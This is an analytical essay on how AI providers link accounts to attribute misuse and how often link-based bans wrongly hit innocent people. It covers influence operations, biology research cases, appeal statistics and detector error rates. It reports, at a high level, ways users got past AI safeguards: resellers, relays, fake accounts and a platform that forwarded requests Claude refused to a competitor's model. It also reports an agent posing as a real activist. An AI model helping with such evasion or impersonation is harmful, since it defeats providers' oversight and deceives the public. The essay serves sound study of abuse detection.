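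The hosting alone would not have proved much, since agencies also host sites for clients. But the account's user had also asked Claude to write the articles, in a fixed format and with a political slant suited to each country. Sometimes the user had the same story rewritten with opposite slants for different audiences. The timing also suggested coordination, since the domains were registered from France within ten weeks, and on 11 September 2025 the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

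Anthropic was much less sure who had paid for the work. The network published 318 articles about the Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government. Anthropic thought one or more customers with a stake in the conflict might be behind the activity, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government had directed it. This caution seems right because the network took different political sides for different payers, so an article's slant is only a rough guide to who bought it.

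Anthropic banned both the account and the organisation it belonged to. It says that in two of the nine influence cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary business. An employee who used Claude only for the ordinary business could lose access through an organisation-level ban. Anthropic does not say whether this happened at LKM.

### A tip about Kenya

The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its service after a ban. Anthropic then looked for coordinated activity in Kenya and found an account requesting tweets in batches of exactly 50. The user told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

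OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the account, but the user's instructions were themselves evidence of deception. Anthropic could have banned the account based on those instructions alone.

Anthropic does not know who the user was. It found no sign of government involvement, though it thought the work could plausibly have been aligned with the ruling coalition. The user also promoted retail brands with the same template, word for word, which suggests they were a marketer for hire.

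A second account with that template might belong to a colleague or to a competitor who had copied it. Operators also teach each other. According to Anthropic, one person behind an influence operation was building a course on running the workflow. If anyone had taken the course, the students' accounts might have looked like one operation even if they worked for rival parties.

### When does a shared doctrine show coordination?

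This problem is hardest in the case of a network aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). Anthropic found that the users shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but still concluded that they belonged to one distributed operation.

The users all used Viktor, an AI agent platform that ran on Claude. Each workspace had its own memory files, where users kept lists of banned words and approved sources, rules for managing social media accounts and ways to avoid detection. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. One user had loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the agent's memory as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. Users also mentioned their contract and the MEK's leadership, and sent material through a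 committee for approval. At least four users worked for the NCRI's official media outlets.

Some of this evidence would be common among people who simply support the MEK. For example, most of the network's output replaced the protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". Suppose 90% of the network's members used that version, compared with 60% of unconnected MEK supporters and one in 10,000 of Claude's other customers. The slogan would then have a likelihood ratio of 9,000 for distinguishing members from the other customers, but only 1.5 for distinguishing them from unconnected supporters. An investigator who used the first figure to decide whether a supporter belonged to the network would mistake evidence of a political opinion for evidence of coordination.

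The founding doctrine has the same weakness, because strangers can read and quote the same political texts. It is harder to explain how strangers would have the same list of banned words and the same rules for avoiding detection, though they might have copied a published guide, or the platform might have supplied the files to every customer. An investigator could search for the text elsewhere, check whether unrelated customers of the platform had it too, and look at how the files changed. If one user added a word to the list and it soon appeared in the other workspaces, the users were probably drawing on a common source that someone was maintaining.

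The approval process is better evidence of coordination than shared political beliefs, because it shows what people did together. Anthropic describes a formal review that passed from content correctors to managers. If one account held a draft and another held a manager's corrections to it, shared politics could not explain the match. Anthropic does not say whether it found such a pair of accounts.

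Working for the same outlet falls somewhere in between. Four journalists at an openly partisan broadcaster may all use Claude for legitimate work, and they will probably share a style guide and an editor. To show that they took part in an influence operation, an investigator would also need evidence that they helped deceive people. There was plenty of deception in this network. The agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and posed as him in live political conversations with his contacts. Whoever ordered that deserved a ban whether or not anyone else was involved. It is less clear what each of the other users did, because Anthropic does not say how many accounts it banned or describe them separately.

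Anthropic judged that a central authority was probably assigning the users' work, but said it could not verify how much control that authority had. This fits the evidence. The common files and approval committee are good reasons to think the users worked within one system, but references to the leadership don't prove that the leaders ordered any particular deception.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in a case on the other side of Iranian politics, where it banned three accounts whose users all invoked "Jihad al-Tabyin" (explanatory jihad), a state doctrine under which Iranian institutions treat propaganda as a religious duty. It attributed each account to a different institution, using the jobs and locations the users had mentioned, the branding on their documents and public information about them. It did not infer from the shared doctrine that the three users worked together.

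Two Iranian surveillance units ran 16 accounts between them and worked in different ways, without sharing code or staff. But both were building software for Arman, a case-management system in which provincial units recorded their surveillance. Comparing their methods would not have revealed this connection. The shared system suggests that the units served the same security apparatus, though it doesn't mean that the same person directed their daily work.

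### Overlaps between Chinese operations

In June 2026, OpenAI reported on two clusters of accounts that it believed came from China. Users in one cluster wrote comments and made images that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that view, and OpenAI calls the debate legitimate, so the opinion was no use for linking accounts. Better evidence came from prompts that asked for comments in the voices of invented Americans, and from work reports about keeping social media accounts active despite detection. OpenAI concluded that the users were likely a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients.

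The other cluster attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to a group of X accounts whose owners falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. None of those X accounts appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to rely on their interactions with accounts that had. They repeatedly amplified the tariff campaign's posts, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours of each other.

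Quoting the same tweet is usually weak evidence that accounts are connected, because thousands of unconnected people may quote a popular one. But OpenAI checked all the accounts that had quoted this tweet and found that all of them appeared fake. This check gives a rough measure of how many unconnected users shared the feature, and it seems that none did. The accounts also dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers.

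OpenAI concluded that the accounts were likely part of one network, but it had a stake in the matter because the accounts were attacking the company. A genuine customer who feared a data leak might also have opened a new account, complained and reposted other complaints. X appears to have suspended all the accounts independently of OpenAI's judgement, which is reassuring.

OpenAI was more cautious about the images of the Philippine president, saying they were not enough to establish a connection with an earlier operation. The difference makes sense because repeated interaction between fake accounts is harder to explain by chance than the reuse of a public picture, which anyone can copy.

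One account can also connect two operations without proving that they are under common direction. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five banned accounts whose users wrote for websites and social media accounts linked to Iranian operations. One user wrote French articles for a website connected to an operation called STORM-2035 and English articles for another operation, the International Union of Virtual Media. Researchers had previously reported the two operations as separate.

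OpenAI described this as a potential relationship, "at least on the operator level". The use of one account for both jobs is strong evidence that the same person, or people who shared a login, did them. It is much weaker evidence that the people who commissioned the articles were working together, since one freelancer can write for two clients who have never dealt with each other.

Some of these users asked ChatGPT for influence content only occasionally, and more often asked for materials for teaching English and Spanish. OpenAI noted this because others had attributed earlier Iranian activity to people with a background in language teaching. But many innocent people teach languages. These users were suspect because their text had appeared on the operations' sites, in one case in a form that OpenAI's models judged to be a rewrite.

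### The Burke Institute

OpenAI's August 2026 case raised the question of whether an organisation is responsible for people who promote it. The company banned a cluster of accounts whose users wrote social media posts about the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. A Russian-speaking Israeli might also write prompts in Russian and use a VPN, but would have less reason to ask ChatGPT to remove those clues.

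Two of the users also worked on the same German Telegram channel, Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine and the German government. One wrote posts for it. The other designed logos for a dozen channels, including this one, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. Both users had also produced material about the institute. Two strangers might promote the same think tank, but they would be less likely to work on the same little-known German channel too.

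The institute "strongly rejects" any link to foreign information operations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports the institute's argument that third parties' citations of its publications are not in themselves evidence of coordination or funding.

The institute's argument is correct in principle, because a think tank can't choose its admirers and someone could promote an honest institute to discredit it. But OpenAI found that the institute's own Substack account had posted replies written with ChatGPT. Unless that account was an impostor's, whoever ran it had either written the prompts or got the text from someone who had. The argument therefore applies much better to the posts by supposed members of the public than to those replies.

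OpenAI also checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to the wrong authors. This is good evidence of deception, but it does not show who ran the site. OpenAI's logs were little help in identifying the operator, because nobody had used its models to write the articles.

The website's list of experts would have been a very poor source of links, because an operation can publicly connect itself to respectable people without their knowledge. Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, reports that the list had hundreds of names, including Radim Polčák, a vice-rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, who knew nothing about it until a journalist contacted him. At least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, were also listed without their knowledge. The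 Council writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that such people "never agreed to be listed".

A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute in article submissions and at conferences. OpenAI declined to say how they were related to the users in Russia. They might have been knowing partners, or the operators might have recruited them under false pretences. Šlerka reports that Meta has also attributed the institute to a Russian operation. If Meta reached that view from its own records, the case against the institute is stronger, but that still would not show what the people in Israel knew.

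### Five biology cases

In an influence operation, covert coordination is itself the offence. One person who poses as 50 Kenyans praising a minister deceives readers even if every tweet is accurate, though 50 real Kenyans could legitimately post the same tweets. Evidence that the accounts share a controller is therefore strong evidence of misuse. An investigator also needs evidence of concealment, because a party's press office can coordinate its messages openly.

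Scientists also coordinate as a normal part of their work. If a provider finds that two virologists share a laboratory and a funder, it still doesn't know whether they want to make a vaccine or a weapon, and the research may look much the same in either case. Anthropic calls the people in its five biology cases working scientists and does not assert that they meant harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries because exposure could endanger them, so outsiders can't check whether it described their work fairly.

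The case that relied most on linking began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. It suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated further, although the classifier appeared to have blocked every related exchange.

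The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve access to AI models. It routed their traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, meaning the content of requests was not kept, which made it harder to compare what the scientists had asked. But the platform's developers had also used Claude through resellers and fake accounts that zero data retention did not cover, and had described academic researchers as customers who disliked being blocked. They built a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

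Anthropic banned all the accounts it had associated with the platform, though the operator returned within days. The evidence against the developers is strong, because they deliberately built a way around the safeguards. The scientists are harder to judge as a group because they had different employers and projects, and one person's application to study a dangerous virus is little evidence of what another customer was researching. They may all have broken the rule against access from their countries, but that is a different accusation from doing weapons-related research.

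Another researcher planned experiments on bird flu and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. They connected through a rented American server and had an email address with an automatically generated username. Anthropic took the concealment as a sign that researchers in such programmes know they need a covert identity. But anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, so the concealment is weak evidence of what this person meant to do with the research.

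The plan itself was more worrying, because it involved making a virus better adapted to mammals and the researcher probably had access to real samples. Anthropic's classifiers kept the work on its weakest models, and the company estimated that those models gave mostly clerical help. That assessment depended on what the researcher asked and which models answered, and hardly at all on linking accounts.

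### The relay with more than a dozen customers

A shared network feature did help in the orthopoxvirus case. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The account had a randomly generated email address, was created shortly before its first use, and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. This account was the relay described earlier, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

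The proxies were good evidence about the operator, who seems to have been reselling access, but they gave no information about the customer who wrote the grant application. That customer spent about an hour on it, and the classifiers did not block the work. An investigator who picked one of the relay's customers at random would have had a less than 8% chance of finding the applicant. Anthropic would have needed information from the application itself to identify the laboratory.

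The number of messages could also have misled an investigator. Tens of thousands of messages in a few days would suggest an enormous research effort if one virologist had sent them, but if they came through a relay, most could be other people's homework and computer code. A provider needs to separate the relay's customers before it can estimate how much help any of them received.

### Location rules and hidden intent

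The last two biology cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing related molecules, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep descriptions of some of them vague in progress reports. Most of this work passed the classifiers, which Anthropic had designed to stop novices from making known weapons.

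Anthropic banned these users for getting access from unsupported regions, which it lists among the reasons it may act against an account. Such a breach is easier to establish than a harmful purpose. But because the bans appear in a chapter on biological misuse, a reader could easily think Anthropic had found that the scientists were working on weapons. A provider could make the same mistake in its own records by labelling these accounts as biological threats. If it then used them as seeds, it would search for people who resemble foreign toxin researchers, most of whom may be doing ordinary medicine.

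Anthropic argues that skilled actors can hide a harmful purpose behind plausible research, and that those who state their malice openly are often unsophisticated. This is reasonable, but risky as a rule for judging individuals. If a medical explanation counted as evidence of cunning, a scientist really developing a painkiller would have no way to show it. The request for vague progress reports is more specific and deserves an explanation, though scientists sometimes withhold details for fear that a rival will publish first.

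Researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist's institution can therefore be a good reason to worry about a project even when the scientist is honest. Proof that the institution had a weapons programme would also not show that a particular scientist knew about it.

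### Nine accounts and a drone swarm

Purpose is sometimes much clearer in work on conventional weapons. Anthropic found a group of Russian freelancers who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They trained a system to tell "enemy" from "friendly" targets in footage of the war in Ukraine, and they tested some of the software on real circuit boards.

Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, but eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Even if all nine links were correct, only one account (11%) had been used for the weapon. Anthropic says it describes a conventional weapons operation as disrupted when it has banned every account it could link to the actor, which implies that it banned the other eight as well.

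Those accounts might have been spares, ready for weapons work if Anthropic closed the first, or they might have belonged to team members who built websites and had no part in the drone project. Anthropic describes the group as a small team that did both civilian and military work, which fits either explanation.

### Searching by institution

The biology chapter also describes a broader search, which is more informative about links than the five chosen cases. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both beneficial and harmful use.

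This search is valuable because Anthropic reported the harmless results along with the worrying ones. If "most" means more than half, at least 18 of the 35 efforts were ordinary science, and a provider that treated the institution as proof of dangerous research would have been wrong about all of those. It would have been wrong more often if it had treated the institution as proof of weapons work, because research with a possible harmful use may have an entirely peaceful purpose.

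Anthropic does not say how many accounts were involved, how it connected them to the institutions or how many efforts counted as "some". Searching by work email address would probably produce fewer errors than searching by a university's network, which students and visitors also use. It is also unclear how the results compare with those for similar institutions in countries that Anthropic does serve. If 35 projects at American or British state laboratories included just as many with a possible harmful use, the results would reflect modern biology in general more than anything specific to adversarial states.

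Anthropic concludes that providers will need information about accounts and institutions to verify who should have access to advanced biological capabilities, and it favours special programmes for trusted users. A user's institution is more useful for verifying access than for proving wrongdoing, because a laboratory can confirm that an applicant works there, describe the project and name someone responsible for its safety. A provider cannot learn any of this from only the laboratory's name in a prompt or its network address in a log.

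## How often are accounts wrongly banned, and who is hit most?

No AI provider appears to publish the precision of its account linking, so outsiders can't tell what share of the people it bans because of a link are innocent. The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company detects violations but gives no error rate. The best public numbers are Anthropic's half-yearly totals of bans and appeals, which outsiders can use to estimate a minimum number of mistakes but not a maximum.

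### What the appeal figures can show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). In late 2024, the earliest half-year it lists, it banned 1.1 million (Anthropic, 2025). The last two columns of this table are calculated from the company's totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed on appeal |
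|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The 3.3% for late 2025 is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of bans that were mistakes. There were fewer than four appeals for every 100 bans, and the figures don't show whether the bans that weren't appealed were right.

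Let *e* be the share of bans that are wrong, *a* the chance that a wrongly banned person appeals, and *s* the chance that such an appeal succeeds. If Anthropic reverses only wrongful bans, then

reversals = bans × *e* × *a* × *s*.

If half of the wrongly banned people appealed in late 2025 and 80% of them succeeded, the 1,700 reversals would imply 4,250 wrongful bans, or 0.3% of the total. If only 5% appealed and 20% of those succeeded, the reversals would imply 170,000 wrongful bans, or nearly 12%. Both scenarios fit the published totals. A low appeal rate is plausible because someone with a free account can often switch to another company's chatbot with less effort than an appeal takes.

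The equation also overstates how reliable appeals are. A reviewer may leniently restore the account of a user who broke a rule, or reject an appeal from one who did not.

The share of appeals that succeeded tripled in early 2026, while the number of appeals per ban hardly changed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising them. These explanations have opposite implications for how well the system was working, and the totals don't show which is correct.

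Mass-produced accounts make the percentages even harder to interpret. If a provider bans a million of resellers' throwaway accounts, the share of its bans that are wrong will fall, even though just as many innocent customers have lost access. Customers who want to know their own risk need the share of innocent accounts that the provider bans. This can't be calculated from Anthropic's totals, which don't include the number of accounts it left alone.

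The totals are even less informative about linking, because they combine bans for many reasons. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, sign-up from an unsupported location and breaches of its terms of service as reasons for a ban. When describing the totals in August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it also mentioned its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. Part of the later increase could therefore come from counting more kinds of ban.

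Suppose 1% of the bans in early 2026, or 114,000, were based on links between accounts, and half of those were wrong. Then 57,000 innocent people would have lost their accounts, but these mistakes would make up only 0.5% of all bans. The overall error rate could therefore be low even if linking were very unreliable.

Social platforms reverse a far larger share of appealed decisions than AI providers do. According to the European Commission, they have reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed internally since the Digital Services Act took effect. Most people would consider it less risky to restore a deleted post than to readmit a suspected fraudster, so the gap doesn't show that AI providers make fewer mistakes.

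### Mistakes that providers have admitted

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrote on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a timestamped copy of the status log, shows that the incident began at 13:26 UTC and OpenAI admitted the mistake about two hours later. By 19:09 it had reported restoring access, but at 21:19 it was still finding more affected users. It closed the incident the next morning, after nearly 17 hours.

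OpenAI did not say how many people lost access or what the issue was. The incident isn't evidence against linking in particular, because a faulty classifier or a software bug can suspend many unrelated accounts at once, just as a bad linking rule can.

Some users say that the repair missed them. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella reported getting a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection of an appeal. An OpenAI staff member confirmed the known issue, but later replied that the appropriate team had reviewed the account and would not restore it. The ban may have been correct and fallen on the same day by coincidence. Neither the user nor other readers could check, because OpenAI declined to give more information about the decision.

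In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) claimed that people who appealed before the general fix stayed banned, while those who waited got their accounts back. OpenAI's staff replied that this user's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it manually, but they did not confirm the wider claim. If the claim is true, some wrongful bans would be counted as failed appeals, and the accounts restored in bulk would be missing from the appeal figures.

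Later that month, a user quoted an email in which OpenAI apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" their account. The forum thread, *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, includes speculation that a fault in the company's abuse and fraud detection had affected many people on 25 and 26 June. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) confirms that some subscriptions were cancelled by mistake on 25 June, but a cancelled subscription isn't a ban, and the notice does not mention suspended accounts.

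The clearest case of a whole company losing access is Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts there on 17 April 2026 and restored access after about 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the notice cited a breach of the usage policy but did not specify which rule Belo had broken. Anthropic's admission of error reached the public second-hand. The index.vn article *Argentine fintech Belo suffers disruption* attributes to Anthropic a brief apology and the explanation that the detection was a false positive. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* also reports the false positive, without naming a source.

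Nobody has explained what triggered the detection at Belo, but most of the employees presumably lost access because their accounts belonged to the same organisation. If so, that link spread the mistake, even if it did not cause it.

If a provider bans a whole organisation whenever it flags one member, each person's risk of a wrongful ban rises with the number of colleagues, even if the detector treats every account alike. Suppose the provider wrongly flags one innocent account in 1,000 each year. Someone who works alone has a 0.1% chance of losing access that year. In a company of 60, each person's chance is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or 5.8%, and in a company of 1,000 it is 63%.

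### Complaints that nobody has confirmed

*Anthropic bans orgs without warning* (alpinisme) describes a similar ban of about 70 users at an agricultural technology company. An employee recalls assuming at first that the ban was personal, because the email linked to an individual appeal, and then learning from the company's internal chat that everyone had received the email. A day and a half later, the company was still waiting for an answer.

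The employee wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or satellites had caused the ban, but had no evidence for either. The post's assumption that Anthropic punished the whole company for one person's behaviour is plausible but unconfirmed. The ban covered 70 people who may have done nothing wrong, but not the company's separate API account, which had the same administrators. That is odd if Anthropic really thought the company was dangerous. The account's keys kept working, and Anthropic even sent a renewal bill for it, though the administrators could no longer log in to see what they were paying for.

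The complaints most directly about linking are also the hardest to check. On 7 and 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, reports that some of them said they had used ChatGPT normally and within the rules, but the system had linked them to accounts it had already banned. Other complaints came from people who had shared payment cards or devices, registered accounts in bulk or resold API credit.

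EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) calls the reports unverified. OpenAI directed users to its appeal form without explaining the closures, and it published no total, according to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) from 每经网, the website of China's National Business Daily. It isn't clear how the users knew that their accounts were closed because of links to other accounts. They may have inferred it from what their accounts had in common with other closed accounts, and users who had broken a rule had a reason not to mention it.

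The timing makes it reasonable to suspect linking. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心), reports that around 2 November OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could use one device or card. It also describes an earlier case where OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" and restored the account with an apology 11 days later. OpenAI had misjudged the researcher's own reverse engineering work, so the case is evidence of a content error, not a bad link.

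### How detectors perform on campaigns they have not seen

Providers don't publish error rates, so the closest evidence comes from research on social media. A detector trained on past campaigns may recognise those campaigns' habits instead of coordination in general, and then fail when new people use other methods.

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested this with more than 160 million tweets from ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states. They compared the campaigns with members of the US Congress, members of the British Parliament, academics and a random group of users. The comparison was demanding because politicians of one party often push the same message and may have staff who schedule their posts. For each day, the researchers drew a network of accounts that had, for example, retweeted one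 another. A classifier then predicted from the network's shape whether the group was running a campaign.

The classifier's F1 score was 0.98 on later activity by campaigns it had been trained on. The score fell to 0.71 when it had not been trained on either the campaigns or the legitimate communities, mainly because it wrongly flagged more legitimate activity. The researchers also found that tactics varied strongly between campaigns and changed within a campaign over time. They concluded that the method needed more work before anyone deployed it at scale.

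A classifier can score 0.71 and still make many false accusations. One of the researchers' set-ups had nine legitimate communities for every campaign. Suppose a classifier scored 0.71 in that set-up while catching 95% of the campaigns. Its precision would be 57%, and it would wrongly flag about 8% of the legitimate communities. If only one community in 1,000 were a campaign, the same classifier's precision would be about 1%.

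A later paper, *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), reports a similar F1 score with the opposite weakness. The researchers combined several networks of similar behaviour on Twitter, trained a model on operators active up to a certain year, and used it to detect those who became active later. By 2017, precision was nearly perfect and F1 was above 0.70. With perfect precision, an F1 of 0.70 corresponds to a recall of 54%, so the model may have missed almost half of the later operators while falsely flagging hardly anyone. An innocent user would much prefer this model to the one in the invented example, despite the similar F1 scores.

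The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the operators in the later test may have belonged to campaigns the model had already seen. Vargas and colleagues made sure theirs did not, so their 2020 test is closer to the real task for a provider that wants to find a new operation.

Other researchers have tried to avoid depending on old campaigns. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) describes a Bayesian method for analysts who have limited information and no labelled examples of the operation they are looking for. In simulations it performed substantially better over a wide range of conditions, but those simulations used a simplified model, so they can't show how many real people the method would wrongly accuse.

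*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) criticises both approaches, arguing that detectors trained on labelled campaigns can't keep up with changing behaviour and that many others assume a kind of coordination that may not exist. Its own system looks for accounts with unusual timing and language, on the grounds that operators are rare and behave differently from most people. But night-shift workers and speakers of minority languages also differ from most people in their timing or language. An unusual account deserves suspicion only if abuse is common among accounts that are unusual in the same way.

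*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (November 2026) notes that researchers still build and evaluate detectors on archived campaigns. It proposes training a detector against simulated operators who learn to change their timing, emotional tone and type of post to escape it. This should help detectors catch operators who adapt, but it does less for innocent users unless the training also includes legitimate groups that coordinate in new ways, such as a volunteer campaign after a flood.

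All these studies used or simulated public social media posts. An AI provider can also see payments, devices and private prompts, which might make its linking more accurate, but some of its customers work in teams and share company cards, which might make it less accurate. The studies don't measure which effect is larger. They show that a provider can't assume a method that scored well on last year's operations will score well on next year's.

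### Shared addresses around the world

The same linking rule can do almost no harm in one country and hurt many people in another. One reason is carrier-grade network address translation (NAT), which lets an internet provider put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one public IP address. The older address system allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. The largest blocks went to organisations in North America and Europe decades ago, which left fewer for regions that came online later.

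Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, studied the consequences of address sharing at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for websites. They trained a classifier on more than 200,000 carrier-grade NAT addresses, about 180,000 VPN or proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber. It was 98% accurate on addresses held back for testing. They separated carrier-grade NAT from VPNs because people choose to use a VPN but usually don't know that their internet company has put them behind a shared address.

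Traffic from the carriers' shared addresses was no more suspicious than other traffic. The median share of requests that Cloudflare judged to come from bots was 4.8% for those addresses and 4.7% for others, and the average was 7% against 13.1%. Yet Cloudflare's customers limited requests from the carriers' addresses three times as often. This is probably because many websites restrict the number of requests per address, and a thousand people behaving normally can exceed a limit meant for one. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing* (Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, 2025) found that such addresses send about 16 times as many requests as unshared ones.

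Brazil, India and the United States have the most of these addresses, but they make up the largest share of a country's addresses in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia. African addresses also have unusually many different browsers and programs behind each one, which suggests that more people share them. A provider that links accounts by address would put the same people at risk of bans, which are more serious than temporary limits on requests.

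### Equal rules and unequal errors

One common standard of fairness is that a system should wrongly flag the same share of innocent people in every group (equal false-positive rates). A provider can apply the same rule to everybody and still fall far short of this standard.

Suppose a provider flags every account that shares an address with an abusive account. In one country, two accounts use each address, and in another, 500 do. In both, one account in 10,000 is abusive. An innocent customer in the first country shares an address with one other account, so the rule would flag 0.01% of innocent customers there. In the second country, each innocent customer shares an address with 499 other accounts, so the rule would flag 1 − 0.9999⁴⁹⁹, or 4.9%, of them, even though abuse is equally common in both countries.

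Ignoring any address with more than 100 accounts would remove all the false flags in the second country, but the provider would then have to find abusers there without using addresses.

Even with equal false-positive rates, accusations can also be less reliable in one group than in another, because precision (the share of flagged accounts that are actually abusive) depends on how common abuse is in the group. If a test catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people in every group, its precision is 48% where 1% of accounts are abusive and 8% where 0.1% are. To equalize precision, a provider would have to use a stricter threshold for the second group, which would make the false-positive rates unequal. It therefore has to decide whether equal precision or equal false-positive rates matter more for a given action. Before a ban, precision seems more important, because a reviewer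 can use it to judge how likely the flagged person is to be innocent.

Flagging accounts by their links to banned accounts adds a bias that depends on how many links people have. Suppose 1% of accounts are banned, spread at random. If a provider flags everyone with at least one banned neighbour (a linked account), it will flag 2% of people with two neighbours and 18% of those with 20, so people in crowded homes and large offices are flagged more often. If it flags people only when at least 20% of their neighbours are banned, it will still flag 2% of those with two neighbours, but only about four in 100,000 of those with 20. People with few links are then most at risk. SybilRank had a similar problem at Tuenti, where new users with few friends looked like fakes.

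A provider therefore has to calculate each group's error rate under the rule it applies, because knowing that it uses a network isn't enough to tell who will suffer.

### Who is most exposed

Travellers connect through hotel and airport networks, where they share IP addresses with many strangers. They may also log in from two countries on the same day, which can look like two people sharing an account. VPN users have similar problems all year, and many use a VPN for good reasons, such as an employer's security policy.

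Migrants who keep a bank card or phone number from a country the provider doesn't serve may appear to be evading its location rules, even if they now live in London or Toronto. They may also pay for a parent's account abroad or let a cousin use their card, which creates real links to people whose conduct they can't supervise.

Price differences make some locations look suspicious. According to Synced, the accounts that users said OpenAI had closed in November included cheap subscriptions from Turkey, the Philippines and Egypt. A student who pays the Egyptian price because they live in Cairo may look the same in payment records as someone in Germany who wanted a discount.

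People without a bank account or credit history may depend on prepaid cards. Abusers like prepaid and virtual cards because they are easy to replace, so a provider may treat the type of card as a warning sign. Sharing a card type is much weaker evidence of a link between accounts than sharing a card number, since thousands of strangers can buy the same brand of card in a supermarket. Someone who uses a prepaid card, a shared phone and mobile internet could show three warning signs just because they have a low income.

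Requiring evidence of abuse in each account would protect the traveller and the migrant, but not the victim of a stolen API key, because the abuse did pass through the victim's account. In that case, the reviewer also has to check whether the requests suddenly changed in subject, volume or origin, which might show that someone else had the key.

A proxy reseller's customers are most at risk after the provider closes the reseller's accounts. The provider may then trace a customer's card, device or writing to the customer's own legitimate account and treat them as part of the reseller's business, even if they thought they had bought an ordinary subscription.

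Wrongful bans may also be harder to notice in some groups. Belo's complaint spread widely on social media before Anthropic restored its accounts, whereas rvarella complained of not having thousands of followers to make noise. If wrongly banned migrants appeal half as often as other customers, perhaps because the form is in a foreign language, counting reversed bans will make their error rate look half as high as it is. A provider that looks for unfairness only in its appeal figures might therefore miss it in the groups it affects most.

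### How a provider could measure its precision

A provider could estimate the share of bans that are wrong by blindly reviewing a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. This review would also help keep mistaken bans from reinforcing each other. If the provider checked 400 link-based bans and found 40 mistakes, it could estimate that 10% were wrong, give or take about three percentage points. If it found no mistakes in 300 bans, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%. To compare groups, it would have to sample each group separately, because a country with 1% of the bans would contribute only about four cases to a sample of 400.

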